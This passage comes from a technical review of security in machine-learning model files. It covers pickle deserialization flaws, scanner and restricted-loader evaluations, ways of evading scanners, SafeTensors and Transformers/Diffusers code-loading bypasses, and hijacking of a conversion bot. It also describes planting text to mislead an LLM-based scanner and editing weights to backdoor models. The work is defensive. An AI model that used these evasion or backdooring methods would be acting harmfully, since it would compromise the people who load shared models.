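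LeRobot can run a model on a separate server, which receives camera images and other observations from a client on the robot and returns the robot's next actions. According to VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-25874, both the client and the server unpickled what they received. The connection required no password and had no encryption, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could send it a pickle and run programs on it. A malicious server could also take over the computer controlling the robot by sending a pickle to the client.

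VulnCheck rates the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 and credits its discovery to the researcher Valentin Lobstein. The flaw became public in February 2026. The record, published on 23 April, lists every version up to 0.5.1 as affected. Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists all versions before 0.6.0, which suggests that 0.6.0 has the fix. On 24 April, the US agency CISA noted that a working demonstration existed but did not report any real attacks.

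Neither checking downloaded models nor switching the model to SafeTensors would have helped, because the malicious pickle arrives as a network message and never passes through a hub. Even developers at the company that created SafeTensors used pickle for messages, probably because a single line of code can convert almost any Python object into a form they can send.

### How much still depends on pickle

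*PickleBall* surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 44.9% of them contained a pickled model in March 2025. It reports that 21% had pickle as their only format, but elsewhere it counts 4,553 such repositories, which would be 27% of the 16,661 in its final measurement. These pickle-only repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

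*PickleBall* found that repositories containing pickles had 2.1 billion downloads a month, and that the number was rising. But about 1.7 billion of these came from repositories that also offered SafeTensors, and many of those users will never have opened the pickle. The more than 400 million monthly downloads from repositories with only pickles are a better measure of how many people depend on the format, though automated systems that repeatedly download the same model inflate that figure too.

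Developers have kept publishing pickles since then. *DITTO* (2026) examined popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 10,125 files with extensions that suggested pickle, of which 9,544 were pickles. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM were among the publishers, and the most popular model had 7.2 million downloads a month. The study counts files, and one repository can hold dozens of checkpoints, so its figures don't show whether pickle's share has risen or fallen since March 2025.

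### Why developers keep using it

People probably use pickle mainly because it is convenient. It comes with Python and can save programmer-defined objects. In an early reply to the PyTorch forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?*, one writer acknowledged that relying on pickle gave the developers less control than writing their own format, but thought the tradeoff was worthwhile because pickle was robust and followed Python's standards.

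SafeTensors also can't store everything that a pickle can. Casey and colleagues note that it stores a model's arrays but not its architecture or callbacks (functions that run at set points during training), whereas PyTorch's own format can save both, along with the current state of training. The problem is greater in scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler kinds of models, because a trained model there is a Python object and not just a set of arrays. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists pickle and two close relatives, joblib and cloudpickle, as the traditional ways to save scikit-learn models.

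Python's developers never remove an opcode, so a twenty-year-old pickle should still be readable if the code it refers to still exists. Publishers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the pickle beside it for users with older software. According to *PickleBall*, conversion can also be difficult, and PyTorch users stay with what they know.

Speed is a weaker argument for pickle. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compared pickle with SafeTensors on 11 models and found that pickle wrote checkpoints of about one gibibyte or more 1.26 to 1.51 times faster. For the largest, at 18 gibibytes, this saved up to 7.84 seconds, which is less than a tenth of one percent of training time for a lab that writes a checkpoint every three hours. SafeTensors was faster at reading all 11 models. Reading speed matters more for a published model, since the developer writes it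 once and others may load it millions of times.

Many developers load only checkpoints that they made themselves, but warnings about untrusted files still apply to them if those checkpoints are on shared storage. Anyone who can replace a pickled checkpoint there can run a program on every machine that later resumes training from it, unless the loader's restrictions stop the attack.

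## Scanners and restricted loaders for pickle files

People who keep using pickle can protect themselves with a model scanner or a restricted loader. A scanner inspects a file before it is loaded and reports whether it looks dangerous. If it misses an attack, the attacker's code runs when the user loads the file. A restricted loader doesn't assess whether the file is dangerous, but while loading it blocks the import or call of any function that isn't on a permitted list. If the list is too short, a harmless model fails to load and the user gets an error message.

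### How scanners inspect a file

Most scanners read a pickle's opcodes without executing them and compare the function names with a list. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist of functions known to be dangerous. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and reports everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, uses both kinds of list. If a function is on neither, PickleScan reports it and leaves the user to decide.

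Users often have to decide for themselves whether a pickle is safe to load. *DITTO* collected Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 recent pickles from popular repositories. Of these, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 were "caution" and 21 were "unsafe". The researchers examined the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious.

Another way is to run the file under observation. ModelTracer, built by Casey and colleagues, loads the model and records the operating-system calls this triggers, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. Because it records what the attacker's functions do, their names don't matter. But any malicious code runs during the test, so the test needs an isolated machine, and an attack that waits a week before acting will look harmless. ModelTracer also doesn't record file reads and writes, so it missed some of the malicious models in *PickleBall*'s tests.

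The DITTO scanner simulates the pickle machine instead. It tracks the stack after each instruction, but puts a labelled placeholder wherever the real machine would import or call something risky.

### Why a list of forbidden functions is never complete

A denylist may include the function that runs text as a program but omit a library function that passes text to it. An attacker needs only one such function that is missing from the list and present on the victim's computer.

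Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, searched Python's built-in libraries and three popular scientific ones for functions that pass their arguments to something dangerous. A language model wrote a test file for each candidate, and the researchers ran the files to see which worked. With some manual work, they found 133 usable functions. Protect AI's online scanner did best but missed 89% of them. ModelScan, PickleScan and Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan missed nearly all.

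Adding those 133 names to the denylists would help, but the search was mostly automatic and covered only a few libraries, so someone could repeat it on other libraries.

A longer list also produces more false alarms, because some risky functions have legitimate uses. One is getattr, which fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, uses it to rebuild part of the model. Most of the 21 files that Hugging Face wrongly labelled unsafe were YOLO models. A scanner that checks only function names must either allow getattr in every file or reject all of these models.

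### When the scanner and the loader read different things

Even a perfect list doesn't help if the scanner never finds the pickle. Machine-learning libraries accept pickles inside various archives and compressed files, partly so that old models keep working. Scanners unpack these files with their own code, which doesn't always match the libraries' code.

Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which five libraries could reach a pickle inside a model file. When they put an easily recognised attack at the end of each route, all four scanners failed on 19 of the routes. They also found nine ways an unusual file could make a scanner stop with an error but still load in the machine-learning library, and seven of these worked against all four scanners. The study included no harmless files, so it gives no false-alarm rates, and it didn't test restricted loaders.

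Somebody had already used this kind of mismatch on Hugging Face. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs (2025) disclosed two malicious models there, which opened a reverse shell to the attacker, and named the evasion technique nullifAI. According to SC Media, PickleScan missed the models because it couldn't properly scan broken pickles and because their compression format differed from PyTorch's usual one. The pickles were broken only after the malicious instructions, so those instructions ran before loading failed.

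According to *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the disclosure, and PickleScan became better at handling broken files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimates from screenshots that the models had been online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a serious attempt to find victims, since they didn't imitate any popular model.

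A "could not scan" result should count as a failed check, because a user who sees no warning beside a file may assume that it passed.

### PyTorch's weights-only mode

PyTorch's restricted mode, weights-only mode, first appeared in version 1.13 in 2022 and has been the default since version 2.6. Its allowlist covers little more than basic data types and the functions that rebuild arrays of weights. It refuses everything else, so nobody has to keep up with new dangerous functions. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested the mode on 57 malicious files built with the kind of function that Liu and colleagues had collected, and it refused them all.

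It also refuses some harmless models. *PickleBall* checked 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that the mode wouldn't load. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Users can add functions to the list or switch the mode off, but they have to work out for themselves which functions are safe to add.

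Some libraries switch off weights-only mode for the user. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so because its models need functions that aren't on the list of allowed functions. Liu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's NeMo also switches it off. A user who follows Flair's instructions therefore loads an unrestricted pickle even with the newest PyTorch, perhaps without knowing it. The mode also doesn't restrict pickles that a program loads without PyTorch's load function, such as the robot messages in LeRobot.

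Researchers have found two serious flaws in the mode itself. One of them, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run code even with the restrictions on. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives a publication date of 18 April 2025 and a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, who discovered the flaw, noted in the advisory that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe, so careful users were relying on it. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in 2.6.0. People who got the mode only when it became the default were never exposed to this flaw.

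The other flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026 and is also credited to Zhou. According to *PYSEC-2026-1856*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, the loader did not properly check certain instructions or confirm that an array's stated size matched the data in the file. A malicious checkpoint could therefore corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw. On 30 January CISA recorded no known attacks, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026).

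These were programming mistakes that an update corrects, which is better than having to guess every function an attacker might use. But the update protects only people who install it. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 packages, from two Debian releases, as still vulnerable.

### A separate list for each library

A single allowlist for all models will always omit imports that some of them need. PickleBall generates an allowlist for each library from the library's source code.

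PickleBall starts from a library's definition of a model and records the types of object the model can contain, such as the layers and settings object in a speech model. It then does the same for each of those types until it finds no new ones. If a type has its own `__reduce__` method, PickleBall also records the function that the method names. This produces a list of what a pickle may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For the 16 libraries in the study, the import lists had between 767 and 1,816 entries, and the call lists had between 61 and 64.

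Reading source code can't reveal every kind of data an object will hold, because Python programs may attach new kinds while they run. Many models, for example, still carry training settings that aren't needed for making predictions. PickleBall therefore replaces each unlisted import with a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it.

The researchers tested PickleBall and weights-only mode on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. Both stopped every malicious model. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), each of which gave the same result as under the ordinary loader, while weights-only mode loaded only 157 (62.3%).

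Weights-only mode loaded every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four, which were Flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models from those four, though it refused two models from another library that weights-only mode accepted. It also refused 36 of the 51 models from the newer version of YOLO, so many of the people who most need an alternative to weights-only mode would be unable to load their models with PickleBall either.

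*PickleBall* compared its tool with ModelScan, ModelTracer and weights-only mode, but not with PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face users see. The researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them. Most of the malicious models came from earlier searches of Hugging Face, and none was designed to get past PickleBall's lists of permitted functions. The researchers accept that an attacker might be able to combine these functions to do harm, but knew of no such attack.

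### Simulating the file and asking a language model

DITTO, published in October 2026, tries to determine what a function does in a particular file. It has the machine-learning library open the file as usual, then intercepts the pickle just before it would run. If the user has chosen the right loader, the scanner and the loader use the same code, which solves most of the unpacking problem.

The simulation records every step, and the record may have thousands of entries. DITTO keeps only the risky steps and the ones they depend on, which cuts the text by 88.9% on average. A language model then classifies the file, based on the remaining steps, as either rebuilding a model or doing something else. For example, it is normal for a file to use getattr to fetch part of a YOLO model, but not to pass program text to a function that runs it.

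The test set had 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. DITTO caught all 92 and raised about seven false alarms per run, a rate of 0.7%. It took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 for the other scanners.

The scanner's accuracy depends heavily on the language model. The standard version used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, the scanner missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a harmless command. It made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. In 7 of the 20 false alarms over three runs of the standard version, the language model described the file as harmless and then labelled it malicious. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. The researchers report one attempt at this, which failed, but a single trial is too little evidence to be reassuring.

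The choice of test files somewhat favoured DITTO. Of the 959 harmless files, Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 and had wrongly called 21 unsafe, so any tool similar to Hugging Face's was bound to do badly on those 21. Nine of the malicious files demonstrated weaknesses that DITTO's design specifically addresses. The published rates also leave out files that a scanner couldn't read. PickleScan's published miss rate is zero, but it failed to scan seven of the malicious files (7.6%). *DITTO* didn't run either restricted loader on its test set.

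### Why the same tool gets such different scores

Pradhan and colleagues tried to evade the scanners with three attacks. They made 1,000 malicious models for each attack and tested them alongside 3,000 harmless ones. All three attacks require the victim to install extra Python code or download it with the model.

The table gives the share of malicious files missed, followed by the share of harmless files wrongly flagged or refused.

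| Tool | *PickleBall* (84 malicious, 252 harmless) | Pradhan and colleagues (3,000 and 3,000) | *DITTO* (92 and 959; scanned files only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Not tested | 100%; 0% | 0%; 28.7% |
| ModelScan | 10.7%; 6.3% | 100%; 0% | 8.4%; 4.9% |
| Fickling | Not tested | 0%; 94.5% | 1.2%; 99.5% |
| ModelTracer | 47.6%; 0% | 10.6%; 0% | Not tested |
| Weights-only mode | 0%; 37.7% | 32.0%; 1.8% | Not tested |
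| PickleBall | 0%; 20.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0%; 0.7% |

PickleScan detected every attack in *DITTO* but none in the study by Pradhan and colleagues. The studies used different attacks, but they also seem to have counted PickleScan's middle verdict, a warning about an unknown function, differently. *DITTO* apparently counted it as an alarm, which raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Pradhan and colleagues apparently did not, since the open-source version of PickleScan scored zero on their three attacks even though Hugging Face's version marked two of them as suspicious.

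PickleScan's perfect record on harmless files in the *ShadowPickle* study means little. The researchers chose models that Hugging Face's scanners, including PickleScan, hadn't flagged.

Fickling's default list allows so few functions that it flags nearly every file, including ordinary models. It therefore catches nearly all malicious files, but it is more useful for studying a suspicious file than for sorting a large collection.

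The 32% miss rate for weights-only mode comes entirely from one of the three attacks. The mode stopped all 2,000 files from the other two but only 39 of the 1,000 from the third. That attack works only if the victim first installs the attacker's Python package, which could do its damage without any model. The loader relies on the Python installation around it, and no list of function names can help once an attacker has altered that installation. Pradhan and colleagues propose checking for such changes before loading. They found only 31 of the usual files listing packages to install among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, so a request to install something is reason for a little suspicion when using those models.

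The paper also reports that the attacks evade ten scanners and four model hubs. Five of the ten scanners were on Hugging Face, where the researchers uploaded a few sample files. GitHub and ModelScope had no scanner for models, and OpenCSG had one but didn't scan the files. The results from those three hubs show gaps in the hubs' checks but don't measure how well any scanner works.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

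A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds good until the scanner has to search a large hub. Suppose there are a million files, of which 100 are malicious. The scanner detects 90% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- Malicious files flagged: 90% of 100 = 90
- Harmless files flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112. Checking every alarm at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, and ten malicious files would still be on the hub. The assumed number of malicious files, 100, is realistic because the rate that Zhao and colleagues found, one in 7,700, would give about 130 in a million.

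More generally, if m is the share of files that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

dm / [dm + f(1 − m)].

When the share of malicious files (m) is tiny, the false-alarm rate (f) matters much more than the detection rate (d). Raising detection from 90% to 100% finds ten more malicious files, while halving the false-alarm rate removes about 5,000 false alarms. For half of all alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless file in 11,000.

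None of these studies could measure a rate that low. On DITTO's test set, where nearly 9% of the files were malicious, about 93% of its alarms were correct. At the same error rates, searching the million files would produce 100 real alarms and about 7,000 false ones, so only 1.4% would be correct. Even the version that raised no false alarms on 959 harmless files could, by a common statistical rule of thumb, have an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms in a million files.

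False alarms are a less serious problem for a company than for a hub. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a team that downloads 20 models a month would see about one every five months and would have time to investigate each one properly. However, the engineers might stop investigating alarms after two or three false ones.

### How vendors responded, and what scanning can still do

Protect AI accepted several of Liu and colleagues' reports, paid them $6,000 through its bug-bounty programme and updated its online scanner. More than 40 other reports were still waiting for review when the paper appeared. PickleScan's developers also acknowledged the findings.

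Machine-learning library developers were less willing to change. The Keras developers closed one route to a hidden pickle in version 3.9.0, but the TorchServe team replied that a similar route was an intentional feature. NVIDIA closed one route in NeMo and postponed a decision on another for a year, saying it couldn't fix the problem "without rendering the application unusable". Scanner developers therefore have to keep supporting odd file layouts.

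The lists seem to be improving slowly. When Pradhan and colleagues ran the latest open-source scanners on the 57 files that weights-only mode had refused, PickleScan flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none. They didn't run those files through Protect AI's updated online scanner, which may do better.

Scanners do much better against attacks that people have actually uploaded. In the same study, PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 malicious files that Zhao and colleagues had gathered on Hugging Face. Researchers had known about those files since 2024, so the scanners' developers had had time to adapt. But real attackers also reuse old methods, so a check that stops them in a fifth of a second is worth running. A hub can also rescan its whole collection after someone discovers a new attack, which a restricted loader on one person's computer can't do.

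Liu and colleagues prefer better scanning on the hubs, because restricted loaders make extra work for every user and still refuse many good models. That is a reasonable argument for what hubs should do, but it gives an individual user little reason to rely on a clean scan, since weights-only mode is already on by default in current versions of PyTorch and is enough for most popular models. When a model won't load in that mode, it is safer to look for a SafeTensors copy. If there isn't one, the user can scan the pickle and then open it in an isolated container with no passwords, network connection or access to shared storage.

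## SafeTensors, and what a format without code does not protect against

Unlike a pickle, a SafeTensors file gives the loader no instructions to follow, only numbers and a header that describes them.

### The layout of the file

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the library that reads and writes the format, describes a SafeTensors file as having three parts. The first eight bytes hold a whole number, N, the length of the header. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, a common text format for names and values. The rest of the file holds the model's numbers, one array after another.

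For each array, the header gives the name, the type of number, the shape, and the offsets where the array begins and ends. The offsets count from the start of the numbers, not from the start of the file. The header may also include a notes section, which can hold only text.

Suppose a tiny model has two arrays. One, called "weight", has two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers, which take up 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The other, called "bias", has four 16-bit numbers, which take up 4 × 2 = 8 bytes. This is the header, without the line break:

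`{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},`
`"bias":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}`

It is 120 characters long, so the whole file takes up 8 + 120 + 32 = 160 bytes:

| Bytes | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 8 | The number 120 |
| 8–127 | 120 | The header |
| 128–151 | 24 | The six numbers in "weight" |
| 152–159 | 8 | The four numbers in "bias" |

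An attacker can put any text in a SafeTensors file's tensor names and metadata, including program code. But the format has no equivalent of the pickle opcodes that import and call a function, so the loader treats the code as plain text.

The offsets also make loading faster, because a program can read the header and then fetch only the arrays it needs. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, a large open language model, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with SafeTensors and ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files. Many developers may have switched to SafeTensors for the speed rather than the security.

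### What the loader checks

The source code of version 0.7.0, in docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, makes these checks before it hands over any numbers:

1. The header is at most 100 million bytes long and fits inside the file.
2. The header is valid JSON in the expected form.
3. The first array starts at offset 0, and every later array starts exactly where the one before it ends.
4. The size of each array, calculated from its shape and type of number, matches the distance between its offsets.
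5. The last array ends at the last byte of the file.

If the header of the tiny model placed "bias" at 28 to 36, there would be a four-byte gap and the file would fail the third check. If the header gave "weight" a shape of two by four, that array would need 32 bytes instead of 24, and the file would fail the fourth. A file with extra data at the end fails the fifth.

The fourth check also rejects shapes so large that the result of the multiplication would not fit in the integer used to store it. Otherwise the result could wrap around to a small number, and an enormous array could appear to fit into a few bytes.

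The rules against gaps and surplus bytes prevent a file from carrying undeclared data, which could make it a polyglot (a file valid in two formats at once). They don't guarantee that the declared data is a model, because the loader doesn't check whether the numbers in the named arrays make sense.

### The 2023 audit

In March 2023, two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week examining the SafeTensors library for Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, including three of medium severity and none of high severity.

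The most notable finding was that the loader didn't yet make the fifth check, so anyone could append a second file to a SafeTensors model. The auditors built examples that were also valid PDF, ZIP, Keras and TFRecords files, and their PDF report is also a ZIP archive containing them. Two programs can therefore load different models from the same file. A company might inspect and approve the SafeTensors model, while another program opens a backdoored Keras model from the same bytes.

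Hugging Face resolved nine of the findings by the end of April. The tenth concerned empty arrays, which Hugging Face banned and then had to allow again because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

Some findings were "resolved" by improving the documentation. For example, a header could list the same array name twice. Hugging Face's loader rejects such a file, but many JSON readers silently keep either the first entry or the last, so two programs could again load different weights. The documentation now forbids duplicate names and warns that some readers may not enforce this. The auditors also suggested two larger changes, replacing JSON and adding a signature and version number at the start of the file, but neither has been made.

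In EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the three organisations took the results as grounds for making SafeTensors their default format. That was reasonable, but the auditors examined one version of one library, and anyone can write another reader for the format. One individual's bug report, *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, describes a C++ reader that leaves validation to a separate function. A program that doesn't call that function can read memory beyond the end of an array. The reporter says that this doesn't by itself let an attacker run code, but it shows that the protection depends on the loader as well as the format.

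### Who uses it

SafeTensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), Matt White, the foundation's technology chief for AI, calls it a de facto standard for distributing open-weight models. His employer now hosts the project and has a reason to praise it, but the download figures in *PickleBall* are consistent with his claim. Most downloads from repositories that contained pickles came from those that also offered SafeTensors.

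*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were older than the SafeTensors format and had changed in 2024. Many of their SafeTensors files came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool, although most developers who received a proposed conversion ignored it. The tool's security therefore affects many models.

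### Code in the same repository

Reading a SafeTensors file does not execute code from it, as long as the loader has no exploitable bugs. But this protection covers only that file, and loading a model usually involves several.

A SafeTensors file stores a model's arrays but not the code that does calculations with them. For common designs, that code is already in a library such as Transformers, and a small configuration file specifies which design to use. The author of an unusual design can instead put Python code in the repository and point to it in the configuration file. Running that code is as risky as opening a stranger's pickle file. Transformers and its sister library Diffusers, which runs models that generate images, video and audio, are therefore supposed to refuse to run it unless the user changes the setting trust_remote_code from False to True.

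A user who changes the setting from False loses the main benefit of SafeTensors, even though the weights are still in that format. Even at False, the setting protects users only if the library checks it everywhere it could import downloaded code, and in 2026 researchers found several places where the libraries didn't.

### The Transformers flaw reported in June 2026

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes CVE-2026-4372, which let a model's configuration file start a stranger's program with trust_remote_code at False. The security company traced it to a combination of three design decisions:

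- Transformers copied almost every field of the configuration file into its own settings, including private settings that only the library was meant to change.
- One of the private settings chose the code for attention, a central calculation in language models.
- If that setting looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers downloaded the Python package there and imported it without asking the user.

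An attacker needed only one extra field in the configuration and a second repository containing the code. The weights themselves could have been a harmless SafeTensors file.

Pluto Security says the flaw affected versions from 4.56.0, released in August 2025, up to 5.2.x, and only on computers with an optional package called kernels. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the US government's record, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate, since the company identified the release that introduced the faulty code. Version 5.3.0 fixes the flaw. The company advises searching saved configuration files for a field called `_attn_implementation_internal`, which is a warning sign in a downloaded model.

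The vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads in six months, a figure that SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) repeated. That figure greatly overstates the exposure, because the attack also requires the kernels package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% as many. This requirement surely both reduced the risk and concentrated it. Pluto Security argues that it only concentrated the risk, because the package is common on the powerful machines that hold valuable credentials. The company demonstrated the attack but doesn't report any victims.

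Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after receiving the report. But the release notes mentioned it only in a short item about kernels, and the CVE appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Many of the people downloading them had probably seen no reason to update quickly.

The fix blocks two private fields by name and requires permission for kernels from outside an official Hugging Face collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, for the same reason that allowlists work better than denylists for pickles. Another flaw became public the same week. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records that in Transformers 5.2.0, a malicious repository could bypass trust_remote_code when a user loaded a LightGlue image-matching model.

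### The Diffusers flaws

Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe a group of flaws in Diffusers, which has about seven million downloads a month. The library first downloaded a model's files and checked them for custom code. It then reread the configuration from disk and imported any code it found. The `trust_remote_code` check happened only in the first stage, so an attacker could bypass it by making the second stage find code that the first had missed.

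In CVE-2026-44827, the two stages looked for different file names. When the user didn't name any custom code, the second stage converted None, Python's value for "nothing", into a file name and looked for None.py. The first stage didn't treat that file as custom code, so it did not flag it.

CVE-2026-45804 depends on timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, and each request took the newest version available at that moment. An attacker who changed the repository between the two could get unchecked code onto the user's machine. Zaban and Shani put the gap at about 0.3 seconds, too short to target one person, but the owner of a popular model could keep making the change and reversing it. If r is the number of new downloads per second and w the length of the gap, each change catches r × w users on average. At 10,000 new downloads a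 day, that is

(10,000 / 86,400) × 0.3 ≈ 0.035,

or about one victim for every 29 changes. The attack would also leave clues. Anyone who began a download while the malicious version was in place would see an error message about custom code, and if each change lasted ten seconds, that would be about 33 people for every victim.

A GitHub user called Vancir found three more routes, which share the identifier CVE-2026-44513. In one, the model came from one repository and the custom code from another, but Diffusers searched only the first for code. In the other two, the model was already on the user's disk, so Diffusers skipped the download stage and therefore the check. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* attributes all three to the check being in the download function instead of at the point where the library imports code.

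Diffusers 0.38.0 moves the check to that point. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May. Chainguard, a company that maintains secure software packages, lists the fix for the timing flaw as pending in its advisory *CGA-vr98-fx2f-g8v3* because Diffusers 0.38.0 needed a version of the SafeTensors library that was still a prerelease.

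Zaban and Shani also found a timing flaw in Transformers that affects people who set trust_remote_code to True. They may read and approve the code in a repository, then receive a newer version when the model loads. Transformers prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Specifying exact versions of both the model and its code avoids this.

Libraries this large will probably have more such flaws, so Pluto Security recommends loading unfamiliar models in an isolated container with no credentials and no outgoing network connection. The same precaution makes sense for a pickle, and it is still needed with SafeTensors when the rest of the repository comes from a stranger.

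### Somebody has to open the pickle

A program that converts a pickle to SafeTensors must first open the pickle, with all the risks that involves.

The 2023 auditors noticed this problem in Hugging Face's conversion script. They couldn't rate its severity because they didn't know whether the company ran the script on its own hub. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, which help a person running the script by hand but not an automated service.

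Hugging Face had such a service. Anyone could enter the name of any public repository, and the service would convert the model and propose the new file to the repository's owner through an official account called SFconvertbot. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published by the security firm HiddenLayer in 2024, showed that the service used the same script and still opened pickles without restrictions.

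HiddenLayer's researchers added code to a copy of AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, and submitted it. The service ran the code, which contacted the researchers' server. The script compared the sizes of the old and new files and would stop if they differed by more than 1%, but the malicious code was already running in the same program by then and could replace that check with a harmless function.

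The researchers could probably also have taken the password-like token that let SFconvertbot propose changes, but they chose not to. With the token, an attacker could have sent altered models to any public repository under a trusted account's name. HiddenLayer also built an imitation of the service and showed that injected code could stay active for later visitors. On the real service, that might have let an attacker alter every model that other people converted.

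SFconvertbot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer said that someone might already have exploited the service but presented no evidence of it.

PyTorch's weights-only mode would reject a pickle like HiddenLayer's if the converter uses a recent version of PyTorch and leaves the mode on. A careful operator would also open each pickle in a fresh container with no token or network connection, and have a separate program publish the result.

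Restricting what a pickle can run during conversion protects the model's weights as well as the machine. Without restrictions, code in the pickle can change the weights just before the converter saves them, much as Sleepy Pickle changes a model in memory. The new file would be valid SafeTensors and contain no trace of the code, but it would hold the weights the attacker chose.

### Altered weights

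If an attacker replaces one of the six numbers in the tiny model's "weight" array with another, the file is still 160 bytes long and its header is still correct, so it passes all five of the loader's checks. Hugging Face warns that the loader doesn't reject infinities or NaN, a value meaning "not a number". A defender can search for those with a few lines of code, which would catch crude sabotage but not one plausible number replaced by another.

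Detecting a subtler change depends mainly on having a trusted copy of the original. With one, comparing the files' fingerprints reveals any change, and comparing the arrays one by one shows where it is. The edit that made GPT-2-XL recommend bleach for flu affected about a thousandth of the model's data, so it would stand out in such a comparison, though the comparison would not explain what the edit did. Without a comparison, HiddenLayer points out, the owner of a repository may unknowingly accept an altered version.

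Conversion from a pickle to SafeTensors is easier to check than conversion to GGUF. If the precision stays the same, every number should be exactly equal in the two files, so a single difference is a reason to investigate. An owner can compare the two files before accepting the converted one, as long as the pickle loads in weights-only mode.

An insurer that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger has no original copy to compare it with, and comparing it with the base model would mostly show the effects of the fine-tuning. The insurer can only test the model, and testing can easily miss a backdoor. It would also have to test with the chat template it plans to use, because a different template can change the answers even when the weights are identical.

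## GGUF files, their parser errors and their chat templates

Like SafeTensors, GGUF gives a file no way to call functions on the user's computer. But programs that read GGUF files have repeatedly miscalculated how much memory a file needs, and an attacker may be able to exploit these errors to run code. A GGUF file also usually carries a chat template, which can change a model's answers even when the software has no bugs.

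### The layout of the file

A GGUF file has five parts, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters GGUF, the format version, the number of arrays and the number of metadata entries |
| Metadata table | Names and values, including the model's design, the tokeniser data and the chat template |
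| Tensor table | The name, shape, number type and position of each array of weights (a tensor) |
| Padding | Filler that makes the weights start at a round position |
| Weights | The numbers themselves |

The weights normally start at a multiple of 32 bytes. If the tables end at byte 1,000, for example, the file has 24 bytes of padding and the weights start at byte 1,024. A file can specify a number other than 32 in its metadata.

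The loader first reads the tables, then fetches the weights at the positions they list. It ignores anything after the last array, whereas SafeTensors' loader rejects files with extra bytes.

### How a total can come out too small

A loader must reserve enough memory to hold a file's data before copying it. The loader calculates this amount from numbers in the file, which an attacker can set to anything.

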